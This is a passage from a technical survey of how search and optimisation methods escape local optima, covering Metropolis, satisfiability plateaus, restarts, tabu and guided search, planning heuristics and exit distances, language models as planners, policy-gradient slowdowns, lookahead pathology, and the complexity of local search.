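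For example, let *n* be 10,000, with a drop of 4 over four steps and a rise of 8 over the next four. The elitist algorithm must flip six particular bits at once, which takes on the order of 10²⁴ attempts. At *T* = 1, and ignoring constant factors, Metropolis needs between about 200,000 and 1.5 million evaluations. If both slopes become ten times as steep, the elitist algorithm needs the same number of attempts, but Metropolis at the same temperature needs at least 10¹⁷ evaluations.

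Raising the temperature tenfold offsets a tenfold increase in a valley's depth, so what matters is depth relative to temperature. The temperature can't rise without limit, because the program must still be more likely to move up than down on each slope. Oliveto and colleagues show that with a well-chosen temperature, the running time of Metropolis grows exponentially with the length *ℓ*₁, but the base is a constant rather than *n*, as it is for the elitist algorithm.

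They also studied a chain of such valleys in which each peak is higher than the last by *d*₂ − *d*₁. When Metropolis moves from one peak to a neighbouring one, the odds of going backwards rather than forwards are exp(−(*d*₂ − *d*₁)/*T*). If the rise between peaks equals the temperature, 73 percent of these moves go forwards, and the time to cross the whole chain is proportional to the number of valleys.

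On a path, half of the moves lead forwards. In most problems, a program at the bottom of a valley has far more ways back than forward, which can reverse the comparison. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023) calls the valley functions "essentially" one-dimensional and tests Metropolis on "cliff" functions instead. In one example, a string of 150 bits scores one point for each 1 until it has 142 of them. The next 1 lowers the score by three points, and after that the score rises again up to the best string, which is all ones.

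Metropolis can get past the cliff by accepting a single loss, but it usually goes straight back. Just below the cliff, the string has 143 ones and 7 zeros, and flipping any bit improves the score, so 95 percent of the time the next step flips a 1 and returns to the top of the cliff. From the top, the elitist algorithm has to flip at least four of the eight zeros at once, but any four will do, which gives it many ways past the cliff.

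Doerr and colleagues ran experiments on functions of this kind and found that, averaged over 100 runs, Metropolis was clearly slower than every elitist algorithm they tried. They also prove that it is slower on most cliff functions even at its best temperature, and they conclude that nobody yet fully understands why Metropolis so often works well in practice. In their preliminary experiments, Metropolis generally did better when it could flip several bits at once, which suggests combining the two ideas.

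Metropolis does win on some standard test problems. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) studies one called DLB, in which every local optimum has a better solution two bit flips away. The paper proves that a broad class of elitist methods that keep one solution at a time need at least on the order of *n*³ evaluations. Doerr and colleagues report that Metropolis is faster on DLB by roughly a factor of *n*.

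### Plateaus in satisfiability problems

The valleys in these proofs have whatever shape their designers chose. In *When Gravity Fails*, Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz measured the obstacles that arise in a more natural problem, Boolean satisfiability. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. In the version they used, each clause specifies a value for each of three variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value. The search tries to minimise the number of unsatisfied clauses, and each move flips one variable.

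Researchers ran GSAT, a local search program that always flips the variable that leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied, until it reached a chosen number of unsatisfied clauses. They then mapped the whole connected region with that same number. They called the region a bench if some step off it lowered the number, and a local minimum if none did.

With 100 variables, about 85 percent of the regions with one unsatisfied clause were local minima. For problems with 430 clauses, half of these minima had no more than about 48 states, but 35 of the 900 had more than 1,000, and some had as many as 10,000. Benches were typically 10 to 30 times as large as minima. Most benches had many exits, but a few had very few, and a program moving at random could spend a long time on one of those.

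To find out how deep the minima were, Frank and colleagues took 1,000 smaller problems and searched outwards from each minimum until the score began to improve again. Usually this meant leaving only one more clause unsatisfied. They counted a route as an escape if the score improved after getting worse, even if it only returned to its old value, so reaching a better score may take a larger loss. Still, Metropolis at *T* = 1 accepts a loss of one clause 37 percent of the time. Finding the right way out is a much larger obstacle here than depth, since a systematic search may have to examine tens of thousands of states first.

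The landscape's shape also depends on how the problems are built. Frank and colleagues built a second set of problems from ten groups of ten variables, with only a few clauses linking the groups. These problems tended to have proportionally fewer local minima, but the minima were five to ten times as large, and the benches were larger with fewer exits. They took considerably longer to solve. All these figures describe regions that GSAT reached, so the mix might be different for another program.

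### Restarts and memory

The simplest way to leave a local optimum is to start again from a random point. If each start succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of starts is 1/*p*. On the row of nine, *p* is 4/9, so a climber needs 2.25 starts on average. The 17-unit student networks from the previous section would need about eight. The expected number does not depend on the height or width of the barriers.

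Restarts become inefficient in large problems because each one discards everything the last attempt got right. Suppose a problem consists of 20 separate copies of the nine-position row, and the score is the sum of the heights. A random start leads to the top of every row with probability (4/9)²⁰, so full restarts take about 11 million attempts on average.

Iterated local search keeps most of the current solution, scrambles the rest, and climbs again. It accepts the new solution if it is no worse than the old one. If each round scrambles one of the 20 rows, the program needs only about 135 rounds on average. So few rounds are enough because the rows do not affect each other. When rows do affect each other, scrambling a small part may lead back to the same optimum, and scrambling a large part is little better than a full restart.

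Tabu search always moves to the best available neighbour, even if it is worse than the current solution, but forbids recent solutions or the reversal of recent moves. From position 2 it steps to position 3, the better of its two neighbours. It cannot return, so it continues to 4 and 5 and reaches the top in five moves. Remembering one position is enough on a row. In a satisfiability problem with a local minimum made up of 10,000 states, a program can wander for a long time without repeating a recent state, so a short list may not force it out.

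Guided local search changes the objective instead of forbidding moves. Each time the program gets stuck, it adds a penalty to some feature of the current solution, such as a long road in a delivery route, and continues with the penalised score. On the row of nine, suppose the penalty lowers the current position by 1 whenever the climber is stuck. Nine penalties, spread over positions 1 to 3, lower the hill enough for the climber to cross the valley and climb to position 7. Penalising a feature works faster than penalising a single position because it affects every solution that has the feature. Penalties can also make good solutions score worse, so the program records the best one by the original score.

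### Smoothing and lifting

Graduated optimisation begins with a smoothed version of the objective and removes the smoothing in stages, starting each stage where the last one ended. If every height in the row of nine becomes the average of the heights within two positions of it, position 2 has a height of 4, position 1 has 4.25 and position 3 has 4.4. A climber at position 2 that moves to the higher neighbour goes right and keeps rising until it reaches position 8. When the original heights return, the climber steps back to the peak at position 7.

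The width of the smoothing matters because position 2 is still a local optimum if the average covers only the immediate neighbours. Smoothing also flattens a tall, narrow peak more than a broad hill, so a climber following the smoothed heights may end up in the wrong place. Each smoothed value requires several evaluations.

Lifting adds dimensions to create a way down from a local minimum, as the extra units in the previous section did. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing*, apply it to recovering a large, low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. Because the matrix has low rank, a program can write it as *XXᵀ*, where *X* is a much smaller matrix, and adjust *X* to fit the measurements. The loss can then have spurious local minima. Earlier work had shown that these can become strict saddles if the program works with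 products of several entries of *X*. But the lifted problem is huge. If *X* has 500 entries, taking products of three gives 125 million values.

Shen and colleagues avoid that drawback by analytically deriving a descent direction in the lifted space and the corresponding jump in *X*. When their program reaches a local minimum, it makes the jump and continues with ordinary gradient descent. They prove that the jump lowers the loss if the measurements meet certain conditions. The method uses no randomness, but it relies on the algebra of this particular problem. They also include one illustrative experiment with a neural network.

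Shen and colleagues' introductory example is less convincing than their theorem. Its loss is ½[(*x*² + *y*²/2 − 1)² + 3*x*²*y*² + ¾*y*⁴], which is zero at (1, 0). They describe (0, 0.7071) as a local minimum, and gradient descent stays there in their plot. However, the loss is 0.375 at that point and 0.37485 at the nearby point (0.1, 0.6928), so (0, 0.7071) is a degenerate saddle. The example therefore does not show an escape from a true local minimum.

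Adding real dimensions to *X* also has drawbacks. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Zhang in which the number of columns *X* needs before every solution is correct depends on how much the measurements distort the size of low-rank matrices. If the distortion constant is 0.5, one column more than the true rank is enough, but at 0.9 the number of columns must exceed 81 times the true rank. They also cite a finding from the same year that extra columns can make gradient descent exponentially slower.

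### Deception, populations and novelty

An objective is deceptive when following it leads away from the goal. Suppose a string of 20 bits scores one point for each 0, except that the string of all ones scores 21. A climber that always takes the best flip ends at all zeros unless it starts with at least 19 ones. Only 21 of about a million strings meet that condition, so random restarts would take about 50,000 attempts on average. Starting from all zeros, Metropolis would have to accept 19 losses before the score gave any indication of the better solution.

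Jump, a standard test function, has a deceptive valley, where every improving step leads back to the local optimum. Doerr and colleagues cite a proof that Metropolis needs exponential time on it. Cliff functions differ because the score beyond the edge rises towards the goal. A user who knows that a valley is deceptive has good reason to prefer long jumps to accepting many small losses.

A population of solutions can explore several regions at once, but the usual way of choosing which solutions to keep makes this harder. Suppose a program on the row of nine has one solution at position 2, with height 6, and a new one at position 5, with height 4. If it keeps only the higher one, it discards the solution at position 5, from which a simple climb leads to the global optimum. *The effect of elitist fitness-based selection on the escape from local optima* shows how this kind of selection can reject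 exploratory solutions, and calls the claims that such methods escape local optima "poorly tested".

The program could instead discard even its best solutions. A recent analysis found that this gives no advantage on Jump. *Escaping local optima with non elitist evolutionary algorithms* calls the question of when it does help one of the most fundamental open problems in the field, and claims to answer it with a mathematical analysis.

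Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced, ignores the objective while searching. It describes each solution by its behaviour and favours those whose behaviour is far from anything in the current population or an archive of earlier solutions. In a maze, the behaviour might be where a simulated robot ends up. If the score is the straight-line distance to the exit, robots collect in a dead end near it. Novelty search favours new end points instead, so it spreads through the maze and may reach the exit by a longer route.

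The success of a search for novelty depends heavily on how behaviour is described. In the deceptive 20-bit string, describing behaviour by the number of ones gives only 21 possible values. A program that starts at all zeros and accepts only counts it has not seen before reaches all ones after about 72 random flips on average, but the choice to count ones already supplies most of the answer. If the description is the string itself, there are about a million possible behaviours, and seeking novelty does not steer the program towards all ones in particular.

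No method helps on every landscape. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* identifies functions on bit strings for which any program that learns only from the scores of the strings it tries needs a number of tries that grows exponentially with the string's length.

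## What looking ahead adds to search

A climber that jumps at random or accepts a worse step learns whether the move helped only after making it, while a planner predicts the result first. If the planner's model is correct and it evaluates every sequence of up to *d* steps, it escapes from any state that has a better state within *d* steps. For example, it escaped from position 2 with four steps of lookahead but not with three.

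The computation needed to look ahead grows rapidly with depth, because *b* choices at each step give up to *bᵈ* sequences of *d* steps. If *b* is 10, looking four steps ahead means up to 10,000 sequences, and looking ten steps ahead means up to ten billion. A computer a thousand times as fast can then look only three steps further in the same time.

The actual amount of computation may be lower, because many sequences can end in the same place. On a square grid with four moves, there are more than a million ten-step sequences, but only 221 squares lie within ten steps of the start. A planner that records the squares it has visited can examine each one once. This reduces computation only slightly in problems where most sequences lead to different states.

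### Planning compared with blind improvement

Some writers on advanced AI make the much broader claim that a system that chooses actions by their consequences gets past obstacles that stop a process that improves blindly, and that the details of the system's search matter little.

People who think planning helps a search escape local optima like to compare natural selection with human design. Under natural selection, a new trait generally spreads only if it already helps the animals that carry it. Iron claws would be useful to a predator, but iron requires ore, charcoal and a furnace, and each is only a burden without the other two. No animal has ever made itself iron claws. People make iron tools with brains that evolved for quite different tasks, and supporters say this is because people can picture the finished tool and work back to the steps it needs. Supporters add that a person who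 moves somewhere new can still find food by acting differently, which someone with only fixed habits could not do.

The comparison suggests that planning helps, but it doesn't separate planning from other advantages. Metalworkers learned most of their methods from earlier metalworkers, who had found them partly by trial and error. Blind improvement also produced the human brain, so it can get further than the iron example suggests. And people often do well with little lookahead. A poet may plan only a few words ahead and still write a polished poem.

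To test whether capable planners escape local optima, we need to know how far ahead they look, how they choose which action sequences to examine, and how far each local optimum is from a better state. Researchers in automated planning have measured all three.

### Search guided by an estimate

Practical planners rarely examine every sequence. They use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide where to look first. Greedy best-first search keeps a list of the states it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest estimate and adds that state's neighbours to the list. Because it never discards a state, it eventually finds the goal in any finite problem that has a solution, but it may examine a very large number of states first.

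Enforced hill-climbing keeps less in memory. In *Marvin*, Coles and Smith (2011) describe how it works in FF, a planner that did very well in the competitions of the early 2000s. FF examines the states one step from the current state, then those two steps away, then three, until it finds one with a strictly better estimate than the best so far. It moves to that state, discards the others it has found, and starts again.

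The program therefore looks as far ahead as each obstacle requires. From position 2 it would search outwards until it reached position 6, then step to position 7. Coles and Smith describe a typical run as long periods of exhaustive search between short, quick descents. Discarding the other states saves time, but it can leave the program in a dead end with no way back. If that happens, FF restarts from the beginning with a best-first search.

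Coles and Smith's planner, Marvin, is designed to avoid repeating the exhaustive search needed to escape a plateau. When it finds a sequence of actions that leads off a plateau, it stores the sequence as a single "macro-action" and tries it on similar plateaus later. This enlarges the search neighbourhood, because states that were several actions away can now be reached in one step. A good macro-action can therefore replace a long search, but each one adds another choice to every state, so useless ones slow the planner down.

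FF's heuristic comes from a simplified version of the problem in which actions can make facts true but never false. For example, a van that drives from one town to another is then in both towns at once. The estimate *h*⁺ is the length of the shortest plan for this easier problem. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every problem, so FF uses an approximation.

Suppose a van in town 1 has to take one parcel to town 2 and bring another back. The real plan has six actions: load, drive, unload, load, drive, unload. The simplified plan has five, because the van never needs to drive back. As the van carries out the real plan, the estimate *h*⁺ goes 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It fails to improve only on the first drive, because the simplified plan from town 2 has to include the drive back.

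### How far away the exits are

In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) studied how far a planner must look to get past such obstacles. An exit is a state from which one more action lowers the estimate. A state's exit distance is the length of the shortest path from it to an exit with the same estimate. The path may pass through states with worse estimates.

Hoffmann adapts the terms that Frank and colleagues used for satisfiability problems. A connected group of states with the same estimate is a local minimum if no path from it reaches an exit while keeping the estimate constant. It is a bench if such a path exists but some of its states are not exits. The maximal local-minimum exit distance of a problem is the largest exit distance of any state on a local minimum, or 0 if there are no local minima. The maximal bench exit distance is defined the same way for benches.

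The figure of four for position 2 on the toy row is the number of steps to a better value, which is slightly different from the distance to an exit. No other position on the row has height 6, so position 2 has no exit under Hoffmann's definition. With *h*⁺, the two counts always differ by one because a single action cannot lower *h*⁺ by more than 1.

Hoffmann proved results for 30 standard families of planning problems, called domains. Each bound in the table holds for every solvable problem in its domain, however large.

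| Domains | Largest exit distance from local minima | Largest exit distance from benches |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-Tsp | 0 | 0 |
| Logistics, Ferry, Gripper, Movie, two elevator domains | 0 | 1 |
| Zenotravel | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite | 4 | 4 |
| Schedule | 5 | 5 |
| Tireworld | 0 | 6 |
| Dining-Philosophers | 31 | 31 |
| Hanoi, Grid, Fridge, Briefcaseworld, Blocksworld without an arm | 0 | no limit |
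| Blocksworld with an arm, Depots, Driverlog, Pipesworld, PSR, Rovers, Optical-Telegraph | no limit | not applicable |
| Airport, Assembly, Freecell, Mprime, Mystery, a third elevator domain | no limit (hidden dead ends) | not applicable |

In the 12 domains of the first seven rows, enforced hill-climbing with *h*⁺ takes polynomial time. If an exit is never more than *c* steps away, the search examines at most about *b* to the power *c* + 1 states per escape, and *c* doesn't grow with the problem. Each escape lowers the estimate by at least 1, so the number of escapes can't exceed the starting estimate.

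A polynomial guarantee can still be useless in practice. With 50 choices per state, an exit distance of 1 means up to 2,500 states per escape, while 31 means up to about 10⁵⁴. FF did very well in 11 of the 12 domains, and the exception was Dining-Philosophers. (Hoffmann could construct exit distances of only 15 there and suspects that this is the true maximum.)

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has no local minima under *h*⁺, but its benches are huge. The estimate equals the number of discs not yet in their final position, and no disc counts as placed until the largest one reaches its peg. With 20 discs, that takes 524,288 moves, about half of the shortest solution, and a planner guided only by this estimate gets no sign of progress before then.

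Blocksworld shows how a true local minimum arises. Block B stands on block A, a robot arm holds block C, and the goal is B on the table with C on top. The arm must first put C down. In the simplified problem it can place C on B straight away and still move B afterwards, so *h*⁺ is 3. Putting C down raises it to 4, because the arm will have to pick C up again. Lifting B brings it back to 3, and putting B on the table lowers it to 2. The exit distance is therefore 2. If the task is to rebuild a whole stack on top of a new block, the arm must take the stack apart first, so the exit distance grows with the height of the stack and no fixed amount of lookahead is enough.

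In the version without an arm, a block moves directly from one place to another, and the local minima disappear. Hoffmann is cautious about generalising from this, since plans in that version are also half as long. The result fits the earlier examples, in which changing the available moves freed a stuck climber.

These results support the broad claim about planners only for some kinds of problem. In the easy domains, a planner that looks a few steps past each obstacle always escapes. In the harder ones, an obstacle can be wider than any depth chosen in advance, and in six of the 30 domains a planner can enter a dead end that its estimate doesn't reveal. All the bounds describe worst cases under an idealised heuristic, so a planner may do well on ordinary problems from a hard domain. Hoffmann also reports experiments in which FF's approximation kept much of the favourable structure in many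 domains.

### Language models as planners and as authors of heuristics

Large language models can attempt planning problems directly from a written description. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine of them with Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, and found that even the best did not plan robustly. That conclusion soon became outdated as models improved. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three families of models on newly generated problems and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, while the strongest classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners.

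Corrêa and colleagues then changed the descriptions so that the names of actions and objects gave no hint of what they were. A classical planner is unaffected because it treats names as arbitrary labels. The language models did worse after this change, although Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive. Part of their success therefore seems to come from recognising a familiar kind of problem. We can't tell from the number of problems solved whether a model compared alternative sequences or recalled a procedure that works for the whole domain, which would require little search.

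A language model can also write the heuristic and leave the search to an ordinary program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), the model receives a domain and writes Python code that estimates the distance to the goal, for use in greedy best-first search. The prompt includes an instruction to write code that keeps the number of explored states low, and example heuristics from two other domains. One of these heuristics is perfect.

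*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) applies the idea to problems in which a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. It compares the generated code with a heuristic based on landmarks, which are things every solution must achieve at some point. The table gives the median number of states explored with the generated heuristic, as a share of the number explored with the landmark heuristic.

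| Domain | States explored, relative to landmarks |
|---|---|
| Rover | 2% |
| Lamps | 11% |
| Barman | 22% |
| Robot | 41% |
| Depots | 47% |
| Blocksworld | 78% |
| Towers | 92% |

On problems that both versions solved, plan lengths were equal except in Barman and Rover, so the main gain was in search effort. The figure that reports these ratios plots average improvements only for problems on which the generated heuristic won, which makes the heuristic look better than it is. The gain also varies enormously between domains. Still, the typical saving in Rover was about fifty-fold, and it came from better guidance alone. With ten choices per step, an exhaustive search would cancel that saving by looking less than two steps further ahead.

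### Policies that no single change improves

Some problems require a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state that may arise. In a fully known finite problem, the planner has a complete list of states and actions and knows the reward and the probability of every outcome. A policy for such a problem is optimal if no change to its action in a single state would improve it.

Let *V*(*s*) be the expected total reward from state *s* under the current policy, with rewards discounted by a factor *γ* below 1 at each step. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total from taking action *a* once and then following the policy. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is greater than *V*(*s*) for some action, the planner should switch to that action in state *s*. Taking it once increases the expected total, and taking it on every later visit to *s* can only add to the gain. If no state has such an action, *V*(*s*)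 equals the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) in every state. This condition is Bellman's optimality equation, and its only solution is the value of an optimal policy.

Policy iteration uses this fact. It computes the values of the current policy, switches to better actions, and repeats until no better action remains. Suppose an agent on the row of nine can go left, go right or stay. Its reward at each step is the height of the position where it ends up, and *γ* is 0.9. Its first policy is to climb to the nearest peak, so it stays at position 2 and goes left from positions 3 and 4. At first, only the action at position 4 can be improved. Correcting it makes it worthwhile to change the action at position 3, and then the one at position 2.

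| Change to the policy | Value of that position before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Position 4: right instead of left | 59.0 | 83.2 |
| Position 3: right instead of left | 60.0 | 77.9 |
| Position 2: right instead of staying | 60.0 | 75.1 |

Information about the higher peak spreads back one position at a time, and every change is an improvement. There are 19,683 ways to assign one of three actions to each of nine positions, but three changes were enough to escape the old peak.

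The guarantee depends on counting improvements in every state. If the agent always starts at position 2 and only its reward from there matters, the first policy is a local optimum again. The agent never reaches positions 3 and 4 under that policy, so changing the actions there has no effect on the score. Changing only the action at position 2 sends the agent back and forth between positions 2 and 3, which lowers the score from 60 to about 55.

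*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a version of the guarantee for policies with continuous settings. It requires that the starting points cover the states well, that the available policies include every improvement policy iteration would make, and that the one-step problem has no bad stopping points of its own. A small neural network may not meet the second requirement, because it may be unable to change its action in one state without changing it in similar ones.

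Computing a value for every state is also infeasible for large problems, because a system described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

### Slow progress with policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods change a policy in small steps instead of switching actions outright. In the common softmax version, each action in each state has an adjustable number, and the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its number. Gradient ascent raises the numbers of actions that do better than average. These methods can be extremely slow even when there are no bad local optima.

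A problem with one state and two actions shows why. If *p* is the probability of the better action and its reward is higher by 1, then under gradient flow

d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)².

An action that the agent rarely takes has little effect on its average reward, so the gradient is small when *p* is small. Training takes about 54 units of time to raise *p* from 0.01 to 0.5, and about 500,000 to raise it from one millionth to 0.5. When *p* is near zero, the equation has nearly the same form as the one for the three-weight network's plateau.

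A good action can become rare because the rest of the policy is still bad. On the row of nine, the correct action at position 3 is to go right, but under the first policy this is worth only 56.1, against 60 for going left. Gradient ascent therefore makes going right less and less likely until the policy at position 4 improves, and the longer that takes, the longer the recovery takes. In a long chain of states, each delay can lengthen the next, much as happened at successive saddles in the function that Du and colleagues built.

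Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved how bad this can get. On some problems with |*S*| states and step size *η*, the number of steps is at least

(1/*η*) |*S*| raised to the power 2^Ω(1/(1−*γ*)),

where Ω stands for at least some constant multiple. The quantity 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly how many steps ahead the rewards matter, and doubling it squares the exponent. The result holds with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy, so neither noise nor poor exploration is to blame. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that these methods need different update rules or an added penalty that changes the objective. Policy iteration avoids this particular delay because it can switch to a good action at once, however rarely the old policy took it.

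### When looking further makes decisions worse

Looking further ahead sometimes makes a planner's choices worse in two-player games. In the cases discussed so far, it took more time but did not have this effect. A program that uses minimax looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with a heuristic, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Deeper search usually helps, and it was a major reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue. But in the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl analysed artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect researchers call lookahead pathology.

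Looking ahead can make a program's evaluation less accurate, because choosing the best of several uncertain scores can magnify their errors. Suppose a position is lost because all ten available moves lose, and the heuristic misjudges each resulting position 10 percent of the time, independently. It will judge all ten correctly only 35 percent of the time. In the other 65 percent of cases, at least one losing move looks like a win, so the program concludes that the position is won. Scoring the original position directly would have been wrong only 10 percent of the time.

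*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010), as summarised in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), found lookahead pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and a coarse heuristic that takes only a few different values. More moves mean more chances for an error to be picked. When nearby positions are similar, a strong position tends to offer several good moves, so one misjudged move rarely changes the result. With five winning replies instead of one, the program misses the win only if it misjudges all five. A coarse heuristic leaves many moves tied, so the program often has to guess between them.

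Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argue that a heuristic that makes fewer errors on the positions a deeper search reaches is enough to remove the pathology, in which searching deeper makes decisions worse. This condition is plausible in chess, where a position shortly before checkmate is much easier to judge than one in the opening.

Monte-Carlo tree search, which became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, explores promising moves more thoroughly than others. Its most common form, UCT, scores a move by the average value of the positions it has tried after that move, plus a bonus, scaled by a constant *c*, for moves it has tried less often. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. They varied the critical rate, the chance that each alternative to a winning move throws the win away.

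Suppose the critical rate is 1 and each position has two moves, one winning and one losing for the player who is about to win. The next table follows from their formula for the share of positions that the first player wins.

| Depth below the starting position | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

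The gap between the two moves halves with every extra level. If the program spreads its effort evenly, the deepest levels dominate the averages, and the two moves become nearly indistinguishable. Averaging causes this problem even when the program evaluates every position perfectly, whereas minimax with perfect evaluations would never go wrong here.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT becomes pathological at a critical rate of 1 if *c* is at least √(*N*³/(2 log *N*)), where *N* is the number of positions in the search tree. For 10,000 positions this threshold is about 233,000, but programmers usually choose values near 1, so the theorem alone would be of little practical concern. However, their experiments showed the same effect at much smaller values. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 rounds. At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions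 worse for every setting they tried. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large *c*, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. Minimax showed a similar effect at critical rates of about 0.7 and above, even with a fine-grained heuristic, which departs from the pattern Nau and colleagues found.

Real games seem to suffer much less from this pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that Nau and colleagues found no widespread pathology in them, except in some parts of chess and some variants of the African game Kalah. Like the artificial games, chess often has high critical rates, which were above 0.9 in between 40 and 50 percent of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled. But the rate in chess varies between positions and over the course of a game, while their model holds it fixed. They leave open whether UCT ever becomes pathological outside artificial games.

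Pathology also occurs without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program looks a limited distance ahead on a map before each move. Researchers disagree about which estimates prevent it. Luštrek found that the problem disappeared in small artificial search trees when estimates never exceeded the true distance and were consistent from one state to the next. Sadikov and Bratko found that estimates that were too high removed the problem in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game.

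Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the quality of a program's decisions against how much it searches before relying on the program, because one that chooses well after 100 rounds of search may choose worse after 10,000.

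## Limits from computation, belief and irreversible steps

A better estimate, a deeper search or a different kind of move would prevent most of the failures described so far, but some obstacles are harder to remove. A program may have complete information about a problem and still lack the time to solve it. An agent with unlimited time may hold a wrong belief that keeps it from ever trying the action that would correct that belief. If that action could do permanent damage, trying it may also be a mistake.

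### Local optima that are hard to find

A climber on the row of nine positions reaches a local optimum in a few steps, but in a large problem the climb can take too long. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) defined a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial-time local search, to study how long the climb must take. A problem belongs to PLS if fast algorithms can produce a starting solution, compute the value of any solution, and either find a better neighbour or determine that there is none. Each step is then quick, and the climb must end because the number of solutions is finite, but it may take exponentially many steps.

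The length of the climb depends on how many different scores are possible. Suppose the task is to divide 100 people into two teams so that as many pairs of friends as possible are on different teams, and each step moves one person. There are at most 4,950 pairs, and every improving step increases the number of separated pairs by at least one, so the climb takes at most 4,950 steps. That limit no longer applies if each friendship has its own weight and some weights are enormously larger than others. *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that some weighted versions have starting points from which every route of improving steps is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among those steps can avoid a long climb.

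A program may be able to find a local optimum without climbing. In linear programming, the simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions, and with most rules for choosing the next corner it takes exponentially many steps on some contrived problems. The ellipsoid method reaches the best corner in polynomial time without visiting any other corner. Johnson and colleagues asked whether every problem in PLS has such a shortcut, and showed that some are complete, meaning that a fast way to find local optima for one would give a fast way for all. Ganian and colleagues report that researchers now widely believe no such fast method exists.

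That belief concerns the worst cases. In the studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, local search always reached a local optimum in a reasonable time. In the worst cases, though, a faster computer or a more accurate model would not help much, since the program already has a complete description of the problem.

Lookahead has a similar limit. Exhaustive lookahead soon becomes too slow as the number of steps *k* grows. A faster method's running time might still grow quickly with *k*, but it would grow only as one fixed power of the problem's size, whatever *k* is. Ganian and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such method can always find a route of improving steps to a local optimum, even when one is only *k* steps away. The difficulty is in choosing the right improving steps, which are easy to find individually in these problems.

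Finding a second local optimum can be hard even when finding the first is easy. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy*, prove that finding two is NP-hard for several unweighted problems, including the point-picking task from the hub example. So there is no general guarantee that restarting a search will find a second local optimum to compare with the first.

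Richer moves do not guarantee a good result either. *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1977) examines local search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, a local search whose steps each take polynomial time can end with a trip arbitrarily longer than the shortest one.

In continuous problems, it can be hard even to recognise a local minimum. Anandkumar and Ge showed in 2016 that a program can use third derivatives to escape some degenerate saddles efficiently, but that the corresponding check with fourth derivatives is NP-hard. An example shows where the difficulty comes from. Give each member of a club a variable *xᵢ*, and let the loss be

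(1 − 1/*k*)(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …)² − 2 × (the sum of *xᵢ*²*xⱼ*² over all pairs who know each other).

At the origin, the loss and all its derivatives up to the third are zero. A 1965 theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that a small step from there can lower the loss exactly when the club contains more than *k* people who all know one another. If *k* is 2 and the club consists of three mutual acquaintances, moving all three variables to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.00015, but changing only one or two of them never lowers it. Deciding whether a large club contains such a group is a standard NP-hard problem, so no known program can always tell quickly whether the origin is a local minimum.

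### Random problems with widely separated solutions

A clique is a group of people who all know one another. Finding the largest clique in a club is NP-hard, but that result describes the hardest clubs, which may be rare. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) considers a typical club of *N* members, in which each pair know each other with probability 1/2. The largest clique then has about 2 log₂ *N* members, but the best known fast algorithms find cliques only about half that size.

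One simple method builds a group by going through the members in turn and adding anyone who knows everybody already in it. Once the group has 20 people, only about one candidate in a million knows them all, so in a club of a million the method runs out of candidates at about that size. The formula gives 40 for the largest clique, although the true figure for a club of this size is somewhat smaller. In 1976 Karp challenged other researchers to beat a simple algorithm of this kind, and nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm that does.

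Gamarnik's formulas imply that in a very large club, any two cliques that are 95 percent of the maximum size share either at least 94 percent of their members or at most 11 percent. This is an example of the overlap gap property, which holds when any two solutions close to the optimum are either very similar or very different.

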